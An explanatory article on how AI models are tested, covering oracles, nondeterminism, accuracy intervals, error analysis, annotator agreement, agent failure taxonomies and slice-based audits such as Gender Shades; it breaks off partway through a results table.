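# Testing AI models: error analysis, slices, sensitivity and adversarial tests, and the tools for them

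## How testing a learned model differs from testing written code

Testing an AI model means giving it chosen inputs, judging the outputs, and using the results to decide where people can rely on it. The practice borrows from software engineering, where testers check a program against a statement of what it should do, and from statistics, where researchers estimate how often a predictor errs by trying it on new data. Neither field's methods fully apply to a learned model. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples, and no programmer writes the resulting rules.

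A classifier is a learned model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cancer" or "no cancer" for a medical scan. A language model generates text one small piece at a time. An agent is a language model that acts over several steps through tools such as a browser, a shell or a database. People who test agents work from traces, which are full records of a run, including its inputs, intermediate steps, tool calls and outputs.

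The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) compares two functions. One computes a taxpayer's deductions from income and expenses, and its documentation cites the part of the US tax code that determines the answer. The other transcribes speech from an audio file. A programmer can check the tax function with unit tests, which call it with fixed inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Anyone who can read the tax code can work out the expected result, and any other result is a bug. The description of the transcription function gives its purpose but no way to tell whether a transcript is correct. Whether it should keep the "um"s, or whether one misspelled surname in an hour of speech is acceptable, depends on who will use the transcript and for what.

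A unit test works because someone knows the right answer for each input, the function gives the same output on every run, a fault has a location in the code, and fixing it leaves other behaviour unchanged. These conditions hold less well when the behaviour is learned from data.

### A known right answer

A test oracle is anything a tester can use to judge whether an output is right, such as a known answer, a rule, a person or another model. The term goes back to work by William Howden in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues. They formally define an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of test actions and observations to true or false, which means it may have no verdict on some inputs. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and it is older than machine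 learning. Kästner's lecture slides, *Model Quality*, give the example of testing a function that finds the prime factors of 15,485,863, when the tester may not know what result to expect. The slides also quote Elaine Weyuker's remark from 1982 that nobody would need to write such programs if the correct answer were known.

Learned models are usually tested against a set of labelled examples, which are inputs for which a person has recorded the expected output. The labels provide an oracle only for those inputs. Some labels are wrong, and some inputs don't contain enough information to determine the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality* that the classical rule of one correct output per test doesn't fit a text-generating model, because a prompt can have many equally valid responses. Testers can reuse a scan's label for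 every later version of a classifier, but a person who grades summaries has to grade them again whenever the model changes. This repeated work is a large part of why model judges, language models that do the grading, are appealing.

Even with perfect labels, a model wouldn't have to get every test case right to pass. Nobody would accept a function that computes tomorrow's date correctly for 99 percent of dates. But a cancer classifier that is right on 90 percent of its test cases might be pretty good, in Kästner's view, and a single misread scan is no reason to reject it. Developers expect some errors and ask how many there are, what kind they are, and whether the surrounding system can cope with them.

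### The same output on every run

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

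A language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the main cause to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and can change the order of the additions. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally probable tokens the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. In the company's demonstration, as *The Unseen Variable* recounts it, 1,000 completions of a prompt at temperature 0 came out in 80 different versions. When the arithmetic kept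 the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

Differences between runs compound when the system is an agent. A slightly different search query returns different documents, and every later step builds on them. One passing run is therefore weak evidence that the agent will pass again, and testers have to repeat runs to measure the variation.

Testing a learned model differs from testing written code mainly because the model has no specification, not because its outputs are random. Kästner notes that most learned models are deterministic once trained, so a classifier that misreads a scan today will misread it the same way tomorrow. Repeating the prediction won't correct the diagnosis, whereas repeating a noisy timing measurement gives an engineer a better estimate of the true running time. The Thinking Machines fix helps engineers reproduce a failure, but it doesn't supply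 the missing specification.

### A fault with a location, and a repair that stays put

When a unit test of the tax function fails, the programmer can step through the code to the line with the wrong threshold. The engineer Jeremy Jordan's blog post *Effective Testing for Machine Learning Systems* (2020) describes how this search differs for a model. Suppose a model of house prices predicts a higher price when the tester lowers a house's floor area and changes nothing else. The model has learned that small means expensive, because it has no information about neighbourhoods and the small homes in its training data are mostly in expensive cities. No line of code is wrong, so somebody has to form a hypothesis about the data and check it to find the cause.

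Such a flaw can also raise the test score. Kästner describes cancer prognosis models that used the scanner's identification number, which was embedded in each image. Hospitals use mobile scanners for patients too sick to move, so the number helped predict cancer. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the same link holds where the hospital will use the model.

Programmers can measure how much of their written code they have tested by counting the lines that the tests execute. Jordan found no settled equivalent for a model, whose logic lies in its parameters, and doubted that many people in the industry were even asking for one.

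Repairs to a learned model can also affect unrelated behavior. Correcting a threshold in the tax function affects the taxpayers near that threshold, but retraining a model on extra examples of its failures changes parameters that it also uses for everything else. Changing a language model's standing instructions changes the input for every request. Jordan warns that a new version may do better overall but worse on a critical subset, without any warning. If a group makes up 2 percent of the test data and accuracy on it falls from 90 to 50 percent, overall accuracy drops by only 0.8 points, which a small gain on the rest of the data can hide.

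Sometimes developers fix the system around the model rather than the model itself. According to Kästner, YouTube's recommendation models were promoting conspiracy videos because the people who watch such videos watch a lot of them, and the company eventually solved the problem by adding hand-written rules around the model.

### What held-out accuracy measures

A single prediction can't show whether a model is good enough, so developers measure accuracy, the fraction of predictions that are correct on a set of labelled examples. These examples have to be new to the model, because a model with enough parameters can memorise its training data. Developers therefore hold out a test set from training and ideally use it only once, at the end. They normally split the remaining data into a training set and a validation set, and use the validation set to choose between candidate versions of the model.

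Small mistakes in handling test data can make the accuracy estimate too high. Kästner reprints a program that generates 200 rows of random numbers in 10,000 columns, with random labels, so a model's true accuracy should be about 50 percent. The program reports 76 percent because it picks the 25 most predictive columns before splitting the data, which lets information about the test rows into training. Reusing a test set also inflates the estimate, but more gradually, because each decision developers base on its results fits the model a little more closely to those examples.

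A clean test set is still only a sample, and a confidence interval expresses how far the luck of the draw may have moved the result. For accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent examples, a common approximation to the 95 percent interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a developer drew many test sets in the same way and computed an interval from each, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. According to the *Model Quality* slides, an interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points requires 384 examples. This is the worst case, when accuracy is near 50 percent. At 90 percent accuracy, 384 examples give an interval of about plus or minus 3 percentage points. Halving the width of an interval requires four times as many examples.

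The formula assumes that the examples are independent and come from the population the developer cares about. Ten scans of one patient are not independent. If the test set comes from one hospital and the model is used in another, with different machines and patients, the true accuracy there may lie far outside a narrow interval.

Overall accuracy can also hide failures on rare kinds of input, and collecting more similar data doesn't fix this. It is a weighted average of the accuracies on different kinds of input, weighted by how often each kind appears in the test set. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show a rare cancer. A model that misses all 100 but is right on 99 percent of the others scores 98 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. That estimate is precise, but it doesn't show that the model is useless for those 100 patients. Kästner gives a more extreme example in which 1 in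 2,000 people screened has cancer, so a program that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The problem isn't limited to rare diseases. The slides quote a March 2020 New York Times report that speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft misidentified 35 percent of words from Black speakers and did much better with white speakers.

### Code tests, model evaluation and behaviour tests

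People use "testing" to mean three activities with different purposes. Yan, in *How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems* (2020), does all three on one small model, a decision tree that predicts which Titanic passengers survived.

Code tests check the parts that people wrote. Yan verifies that the function for choosing where to split the tree returns 0.5 on a half-and-half list, that predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and that no passenger appears in both the training and the test data. These are ordinary unit tests in which the tester knows what counts as a correct result, so a failure means a bug. For larger products, Google's training course *Production ML systems* adds checks on incoming data, the servers that run the model, and whether the components work together.

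Model evaluation summarises performance over a whole data set. For example, Yan requires accuracy above 82 percent on held-out passengers. A failure means that the model's average performance missed a chosen threshold, but it doesn't show why.

Behaviour tests check particular things the model should or shouldn't do. Yan takes a first-class female passenger, to whom the tree gives a survival probability of 1.0, and changes one detail at a time. A new surname should make no difference. Moving her to third class should lower the probability, and it drops to 0.0. Lowering her fare brings it to 0.85. These expectations come from the tester's understanding of the disaster, which can be mistaken. The test code can also be wrong. As printed, Yan's check on ticket numbers writes the new number into a field called "ticket", but the passenger's record uses "Ticket" with a capital, so the old number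 doesn't change and a model that relied heavily on ticket numbers might well pass.

None of these checks can replace another, though people confuse them, probably because all are written as assertions that pass or fail. Code without bugs can train a model that has learned the wrong thing, and a model with excellent accuracy can fail a behaviour test that matters a great deal to a few users. Jordan recommends running evaluation and behaviour tests side by side, and observed in 2020 that most teams had automated the metrics but read through and sorted errors by hand.

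### The argument against testing by distribution

Google researchers Rostamzadeh, Hutchinson and Prabhakaran argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021) that the habit of measuring average error is itself harmful because of what it leads developers to ignore. They presented the paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Google's publication list has a near-identical abstract for *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models* (2022), under the name of their colleague Greer.

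Developers often draw the standard test set from the same source as the training data. Researchers who worry about robustness also test on data that differs from the training data, such as photographs from another country. Both groups estimate how likely the model is to err on some reference distribution, which is a fixed assumption about which inputs occur and how often. An input that hardly ever occurs has little effect on the measured error rate, so developers who work to improve that rate have little reason to look for corner cases, the odd and extreme inputs where systems tend to break. Software testers have deliberately looked for corner cases for decades.

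A version of the date function that ignores leap years gives a wrong answer on 28 February of a leap year and wrongly rejects 29 February. A competent tester tries those two days first, but they are only two days in 1,461, so the function would score about 99.9 percent on a random sample of dates. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), a related paper by some of the same researchers, lists among the hidden assumptions of model evaluation that different failure modes are equally serious.

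This is hard to dispute as a description of the metric. The claim about how developers respond is about incentives, and it is supported mainly by comparison with software engineering. The argument also understates the importance of frequency. Testers can always find more corner cases, and one who doesn't know how often each occurs, or how much harm it does, can spend months on inputs that no user will ever send. It therefore makes sense to use corner-case tests alongside the average and give them their own pass conditions, so that a good score on common inputs can't make up for failing them.

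A broader objection is that the contrast is overstated, because complete specifications are rare for ordinary software too. Kästner describes engineers who routinely work from vague or missing specifications and compensate with communication and a lot of testing. Barr and colleagues found that for many systems the tester has no formal specification or automated oracle and must check the behaviour by hand. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, treats every oracle as a fallible aid that may pass a faulty program or fail a sound one.

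Test results for written code are not always stable either. Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that about 1.5 percent of all test runs at the company gave a "flaky" result, meaning that the same test both passed and failed on the same code. Almost 16 percent of the tests were flaky to some extent. About 84 percent of the changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test, and developers sometimes dismissed real faults as noise.

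There is good evidence that learned models and written code differ only in degree on specifications and stability. The evidence is weaker that they differ only in degree on what an error means. Google's engineers treated flakiness as a defect and assigned a team to it, and a wrong tax figure from written code is a bug even if the company decides that fixing it isn't worth the money. A model's wrong prediction may be a bug or part of an error rate that everyone accepted in advance, and you can't tell which from a single case. Kästner considers it an open question whether machine learning needs new engineering practices or more discipline with the old ones. Some of the old ones transfer directly. Software testers without a full oracle have long relied on metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the outputs for related inputs should compare. For example, a tester who can't say exactly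 what a transcript should contain can still require that it stay the same when a faint hiss is added to the background.

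## Error analysis by failure mode

Accuracy measures how many errors a model makes, but a developer who wants to fix the model also needs to know what kinds of errors they are. The usual way to find out is error analysis, which means reading a sample of failures, sorting them into failure modes and counting the failures in each. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, described specifically enough that people can recognise new cases. "Quotes an out-of-date policy" is specific enough, but "unhelpful answer" is too vague because two readers would apply it to different cases.

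### The procedure

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, set out the procedure for applications built on language models. They adapted it from qualitative research, where people who study interviews sort their material in much the same way. With severity added to the ranking, the steps are:

1. The reviewer gathers traces that cover different users and tasks. If the product has no users yet, made-up requests will do for a start.
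2. The reviewer reads each trace and writes a free note on anything that went wrong, without a list of categories to choose from.
3. The reviewer groups notes that describe the same problem. Each group is a candidate failure mode.
4. The reviewer defines each mode, with a rule for borderline cases, so that a second person can apply it.
5. The reviewer goes back through the traces with the finished definitions and counts the cases of each mode.
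6. The team ranks the modes by how often they occur and how much harm a case does.
7. The team turns the top modes into permanent tests. Code can catch a failure that breaks a fixed rule, such as a tool call with the wrong arguments, and a model judge can look for the others. The confirmed failures become test cases to rerun after every change.

Reviewers write their notes before choosing categories because people tend to find what they are looking for. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write the grading criteria before looking at any data. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, similarly advise people to read at least the first 30 traces without an AI agent's suggestions, because these can bias their judgement. After that, the agent can search for similar cases, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each one.

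They recommend reviewing at least 100 traces and stopping when new traces no longer add a failure mode or change an existing one. This rule of thumb works better for common failures than for rare ones. A random sample of 100 traces has about a 60 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1 of every 200.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a company's assistant answers employees' questions about pay and leave by looking up policy documents. It fails 100 of 1,000 test questions, so its pass rate is 90 percent. A reviewer reads all 100 failures. In 40 the assistant retrieved the wrong document, in 25 it got a date wrong, and in 20 it ignored an instruction, such as a request to answer in French. The other 15 had various other causes.

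If the developers fix retrieval completely, the pass rate will rise to at most 94 percent. It will probably rise less, because the assistant might still misread the date even with the right document, an error that the retrieval failure would have hidden. The fix could also break some of the 900 answers that were correct before.

The counts are also uncertain if the 1,000 questions are a sample of what employees ask. The interval formula for accuracy also works for shares, and gives a wrong-document share of 40 percent, plus or minus 10 points. Published error analyses often use samples no larger than this. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) looked at ten papers and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5 percent of the model's errors.

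Developers can rank failures by the time employees lose as well as by frequency. By frequency alone, retrieval would come first. Suppose an answer from the wrong document is usually so clearly off topic that the employee asks again and loses two minutes. An employee loses five minutes when the model ignores an instruction. A wrong deadline looks just like a right one, and sorting out a missed deadline takes an hour.

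| Failure mode | Failures | Minutes lost per failure | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Mistaken date | 25 | 60 | 1,500 |
| Ignored instruction | 20 | 5 | 100 |

Dates now come first by a wide margin, and retrieval comes last. The new order depends almost entirely on the cost column, which real teams rarely have. For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners about an image classifier that names the room in a photograph, meant to help blind people understand their living spaces. The practitioners had to say whether they would deploy it and what they would fix. Most started with the most frequent errors, but two experienced ones started with rare errors because they expected to learn the most from hard cases. None of the 18 had a precise way to judge how severe a failure was. One relied on the model's confidence,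 which has little to do with how a mistake affects the user, and would accept the model labeling a kitchen as a dining room if it gave dining room 60 percent and kitchen 39 percent.

### Testing a suspected cause

A failure mode describes what went wrong, and it is easy to assume a cause from that description. Wu and colleagues built the tool Errudite in 2019 to make people check such assumptions. Their main example is BiDAF, an early reading-comprehension model that answers a question by picking out a span of words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF picked John Debney, who had arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. An obvious explanation is that the model correctly looks for a person, but other people named in the passage cause it to pick the wrong one. Four of the ten people who tried the tool proposed this explanation independently.

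Errudite lets the user write the idea as a precise query and run it over the whole data set. The query found 192 errors of this kind, 5.7 percent of all BiDAF's errors. It also covers the questions that BiDAF got right, whereas a conventional error analysis would have reported a failure mode from the errors alone. BiDAF gave the exact answer to 68 percent of all questions and to 80 percent of those whose answer was a name, number or other entity. Among these entity questions, when the passage also contained a rival of the same type, the figure was 79 percent, so rivals made almost no difference to BiDAF's accuracy.

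Wu and colleagues then tested the cause of the 192 errors by replacing the wrong answer in each passage with a meaningless "#" and running the model again. The model switched to the right answer in 91 cases (48 percent) and to a different wrong answer in 56 (29 percent). In the remaining 45, it picked the same span, which now contained the "#", so something other than the replaced text must have caused the model to choose it.

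The 48 percent is weaker evidence of distraction than it looks, because deleting a model's wrong answer makes it give another, and some of the new answers will be right whatever caused the mistake. The 56 cases are stronger evidence, because the new wrong answer was almost always another rival of the same type. Rivals seem to distract the model in the cases where it fails, but their presence in a passage is no reason to expect failure.

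The same test would take little work for the invented assistant. For each of the 40 wrong-document failures, a developer could paste the right document into the prompt. If only 30 of the answers came out right, the developer would know before starting on a retrieval repair that it could achieve at most 93 percent.

Few of the practitioners Balayn and colleagues interviewed worked this way. Most described trial and error. They would look at some misclassified images, guess at a cause, change the data or the training settings, retrain, and see whether the score improved. Only three tested a guess before retraining. One of them, suspecting that the model recognised kitchens by the colour white, would mask everything that wasn't white and check whether the predicted probability of "kitchen" went up. Retraining is a slow and poor way to test a guess, because it changes many things at once and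 the score can improve for some other reason. The interviews concerned a hypothetical model, so they record what people said they would do, and habits may have changed since 2023.

### Agreement between sorters

Husain and Shankar prefer to have a single domain expert read the cases. This keeps the categories consistent, but it doesn't show whether another expert would have sorted the cases differently. The difference can be large even for a category that seems obvious. Wu and colleagues asked ten participants to reproduce an error group from an earlier paper, "imprecise answer boundaries", meaning roughly that the model picked a few words too many or too few. The participants rated their accuracy at 4.8 out of 5 on average, but their groups ranged from 13.8 to 45.2 percent of all errors. One participant had allowed up to two extra or missing words at each end, while another had required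 a high overlap between the wording of the model's answer and the correct one, regardless of where each appeared in the passage.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two sorters give the same label, but it flatters rare categories. Suppose two people each apply a label to 5 of 100 failures and have only one of those failures in common. They still agree on 92 of the 100, because 91 are cases that neither of them picked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

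$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each sorter assigned labels at random but at the same rates as before. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, *p*ₑ is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, provides a real case. A language model and native speakers of eleven languages read the same wrong solutions to maths word problems. For each one they decided whether the solution mentioned a required part of the problem and then dropped or misused it. Their answers on 142 solutions were:

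| | Native speaker: yes | Native speaker: no |
|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 38 | 56 |
| Model: no | 14 | 34 |

The model and the native speakers agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 solutions, so *p*ₒ is 72/142, or 0.5070. The model labeled 94 solutions "yes" and the native speakers labeled 52 "yes", so *p*ₑ is (94 × 52 + 48 × 90) / 142², or 0.4567. Kappa is 0.0503 / 0.5433, about 0.093. Their kappa was 0.932 on the simpler question of whether the final answer was correct.

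Annotators usually agree more after they discuss the definitions. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators classified the results of an interpretability method and agreed on 71.4 percent of a first set of 21 cases. After they met to settle what the categories meant, they agreed on 88.2 percent for one set of categories and 83.3 percent for another. Agreement shows that two people can apply the same definitions, but the definitions may still be useless.

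### Language models as sorters

A kappa of 0.093 could mean that the category is too vague or that the model applied it badly. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language read the same solutions. The second reading showed that people could apply the category. On the 121 solutions that both readers could decide, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.659, but neither agreed with the model at more than 0.094.

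The prompt explained most of the gap. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, had a slightly broader definition and was told to look for evidence of every failure mode in every solution, which makes a reader more likely to find something. The human readers had answered one yes-or-no question, with an example as a guide. When Beesetty gave the model the human readers' instructions word for word, its kappa with the second group of readers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 solutions where it gave a definite label. Both groups of readers had seen the same example, so they may share a narrow reading of the category that the model then adopted. Even so, a team whose model sorts badly should probably rewrite the instructions before looking for a better model.

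Some of the disagreement came from a fault in the test. In one problem, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the task is to find what percentage of all the puppies have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out that these puppies have spots. The answer key gave 89 percent, but the translated text supports 11 percent, which the Bengali solutions reached. Across 32 solutions to two such problems in these languages, the sorting model found a reasoning failure in 27, while one group of native speakers found one in 4 and the other in 8. One reader explained the missing spots in an unprompted note. Error analysis should allow for the possibility that the test case is wrong, which a sorter who trusts the answer key is unlikely to notice.

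The way labels are assigned can also decide the result. Beesetty had the model look for evidence of each failure mode separately, and half of the 1,546 failures showed evidence of more than one. To give each failure a single label, a program checked the modes in a fixed order and took the first match. Dropped parts made up from 26.4 to 76.4 percent of failures, depending on the order. Putting a different mode first changed the "most common failure" for eleven of the twelve models tested. Letting a failure carry several labels avoids the problem, but the percentages then add up to more than 100.

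Two models can also disagree about how to label the same failure. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled agents' failures on six tasks. Their agreement on the failure mode, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 and was lowest on the tasks with the more complex sets of categories. Human experts then resolved the disagreements.

Some researchers have a model invent the categories as well. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) prompts a model to group errors by the missing skill, so that a mistake about anatomy becomes a "Factual Error", and to put unclear cases under "Hard to Analyze". Such broad categories are useful for comparing models across many subjects, but less useful to someone fixing a medical assistant, who needs to know that the errors are about anatomy. Husain advises building the categories from a person's notes, and describes a tool in which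 an agent updates the list as the person reads, checks earlier traces for each new pattern and picks the next traces to read.

### Taxonomies of agent failures

A taxonomy is a fixed list of failure modes with definitions. A team could save work by adopting a published one if the list fits its system.

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) built one of the largest lists of failure types. They drafted it from 397 failures described in research papers, then tested it on 1,196 failures from GitHub, where programmers share code and report problems. When several GitHub failures showed a mechanism that the list lacked, they added a type and rechecked the cases they had already sorted. The final list has 65 types in 16 families. They also labeled each failure by the stage of work at which it arose, the capability involved (such as reasoning or carrying out actions), and whether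 the agent, its surroundings or both were responsible.

The extra labels separate different causes of the same symptom. A tool call may fail because the agent made up an argument, because the outside service was down, or because the service returned garbage that the agent didn't check. Each cause needs a different repair, but a "tool failure" category would lump them together. Li and colleagues wrote boundary rules to keep the sorting consistent. For example, choosing the wrong tool while making a plan counts as a planning failure, but choosing the right tool and sending it malformed arguments counts as an execution failure.

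In a pilot, before the researchers refined the rules, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Later, a second person labelled 150 of the GitHub failures without seeing the first person's labels, and kappa was 0.65 for the type of failure and 0.71 for who was responsible. For 80 cases from the papers, the figures were 0.72 and 0.79. On the GitHub failures, a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, matched the human labels for type at 0.81, higher than the second person. That figure probably overstates how well it labels failures, because the annotators' candidate labels included model suggestions.

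The mix of failures differed greatly between the two collections. Failures of an outside service or tool made up 26.3 percent of the GitHub cases and 2.8 percent of those in papers, while planning failures made up 0.7 percent of the GitHub cases and 8.1 percent of those in papers. Li and colleagues caution that this may reflect what each group of people reports. A programmer files a complaint when a service returns an error message, but is less likely to notice a mediocre plan. Nearly all this material also dates from mid-2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current agents fail.

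They also compared their list with MAST, an earlier taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues for multi-agent systems. Its 14 failure modes cover faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and failures to check the work or to stop at the right time. By their mapping, 63 percent of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. Most of this is a difference of scope, since MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate. The mapping is also uncertain. When the researchers examined 50 of the failures one by one, the verdict matched the mapping for only 36.

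A taxonomy with a narrower scope can be more detailed. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed debates in which several agents discussed a question over multiple rounds. Their six main categories include faulty group decisions, such as agreeing too early, and failure to recover from a mistake. A debate can have several labels. To check the list, they first asked people to describe what had gone wrong in 200 debates without showing them any categories. The detailed labels covered 93.4 percent of the errors people described. This is a better test than asking people to apply the list, because it can reveal what the list leaves out.

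### Finding the step that went wrong

In a system that works in steps, an early mistake can cause later ones. For example, an agent might open the wrong file, edit it correctly, run the tests and report a puzzling failure. Someone who labels the last visible problem would classify this as a testing problem. Husain and Shankar therefore advise noting the first failure in a trace when starting out. Failure attribution is the general task of finding which step caused a bad result and, in a system of several agents, which agent was responsible.

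Researchers define "responsible" differently. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent makes up a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. Under the first definition, the mistake seems to be the made-up fact. A developer might reasonably repair either agent, but people using different definitions will count the same failure under different modes.

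Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed traces from three agent systems and had experts mark the responsible component and the decisive step. Before the experts discussed the uncertain cases, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. Automatic methods did much worse on the step. The best one named the right component 67 percent of the time and the right step 33 percent, even though the model had the correct answer to the task.

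That method proposed candidate steps, then re-ran the system from each one to see what changed. Reading the trace without re-running the system identified the right step 30 percent of the time. When the researchers also removed each agent's inputs and the system description, leaving only what the agents had written, the figure fell to 17 percent. Complete logs therefore made more difference than re-running, and a team can arrange for them in advance.

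These results improve on *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), an early study in which a model that read a whole log at once named the right agent a little over half the time and the right step in at most 14 percent of cases. The two studies used different traces, so their numbers don't measure progress exactly. The best models in Chen and colleagues' tests, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are well behind those of late 2026. But *A Mechanistic Study*, from October 2026, still describes models as poor at finding the step when simply asked for it.

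An error found in a failed run may not have caused the failure. Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that had reached the right answer, using a method that hid the outcome from the labeller, and found at least one error in 91.2 percent of them. Faulty reasoning appeared in 35 percent of both the successful and the failed debates, while sticking to a wrong view of the problem appeared in 8 percent of the successes and 60 percent of the failures. Someone who had read only the failures would have seen a lot of faulty reasoning and might have tried to fix it first. The comparison suggests that the agents' inability to recover from a wrong view matters more, but it doesn't prove it, since harder questions could cause both that inability and the failures.

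### Failures that nobody sorts

Error analysis can only sort failures that somebody has detected. User complaints won't include a wrong deadline that an employee believed, and a set of failed test cases leaves out every case that passed for a bad reason, such as a debate that reached the right answer by luck. Reading some passing traces helps find both kinds of error, but it takes time that teams would rather spend on known failures.

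Reading errors also won't reveal how a model handles inputs that the sample doesn't contain. Balayn and colleagues gave their 18 practitioners a scenario with such a gap built in. The room classifier was trained on pictures from the web, many of them bright, professional photographs of elegant rooms, but its users would be blind people photographing their own homes. Only two of the 18 worried about how the model would cope with the change. The examples and scores they were shown came from the same web pictures, so they could have sorted every error in the test set without seeing a dark or badly framed photograph.

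## Measuring performance on known slices

A slice is a subset of the data that meets a condition on recorded features, such as "taken at night", "question in Portuguese" or "patient over 70, scanned at hospital B". If somebody had recorded which of the room photographs were dark, a developer could have measured the classifier's accuracy on those alone. Slicing gives a failure rate because it counts successes as well as failures, while error analysis examines only failures. For example, if 30 of 100 errors involve dark photographs, that is alarming when 5 percent of all the photographs are dark but unremarkable when 30 percent are.

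### The performance gap

The performance gap of a slice is the overall accuracy minus the accuracy on the slice. Suppose a model is right on 9,200 of 10,000 test cases (92 percent) but on only 140 of the 200 cases in one slice (70 percent), a gap of 22 percentage points. On the other 9,800 cases, the model is right 9,060 times (92.4 percent). The slice therefore lowers the overall accuracy by less than half a point, and a developer who sees only the overall accuracy has no reason to suspect that the model does poorly on the slice.

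Some tools compare a slice with the rest of the data instead of with the whole. The two comparisons give nearly the same result for a small slice but differ more for a large one, because the slice makes up much of the whole. If a model scores 80 percent on half the data and 100 percent on the other half, its overall score is 90 percent, so the weaker half is 10 points below the whole but 20 points below the rest.

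### How many cases a slice needs

The accuracy on a slice rests only on the cases in that slice, so it is less certain than the overall figure. The simple interval formula for accuracy also works badly on small samples. If a model gets all 20 cases in a slice right, the formula gives an interval of zero width at 100 percent, as if 20 cases had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this. For accuracy *p* on *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is

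$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Correct answers | Accuracy | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

If the overall accuracy is 92 percent, a score of 14 out of 20 on a slice suggests that the slice is weak, provided the developer chose it before looking at the results. The developer still can't tell how weak it is, because the gap could be 7 points, which a team might tolerate, or 44, which would make the model useless for these cases. With a score of 17 out of 20, the developer can't tell whether there is a gap.

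The remedy is to collect more cases from the slice, preferably by searching for them rather than sampling at random. Measuring an accuracy of 70 percent to within 5 points takes about 320 cases. If the slice makes up 2 percent of the data, a random sample would need about 16,000 labelled cases to contain that many. A team that adds cases from one slice must weight each slice by its real share of the data when it computes overall accuracy.

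### Commercial face analysis

The best-known use of slicing is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling these programs in the spring of 2017. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing collections of test photographs, in which 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the people had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of the people in one collection, a US government benchmark called IJB-A.

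They therefore built their own test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

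| | Overall accuracy | Darker-skinned women | Gap in points | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 79.2% | 14.5 | 100% |
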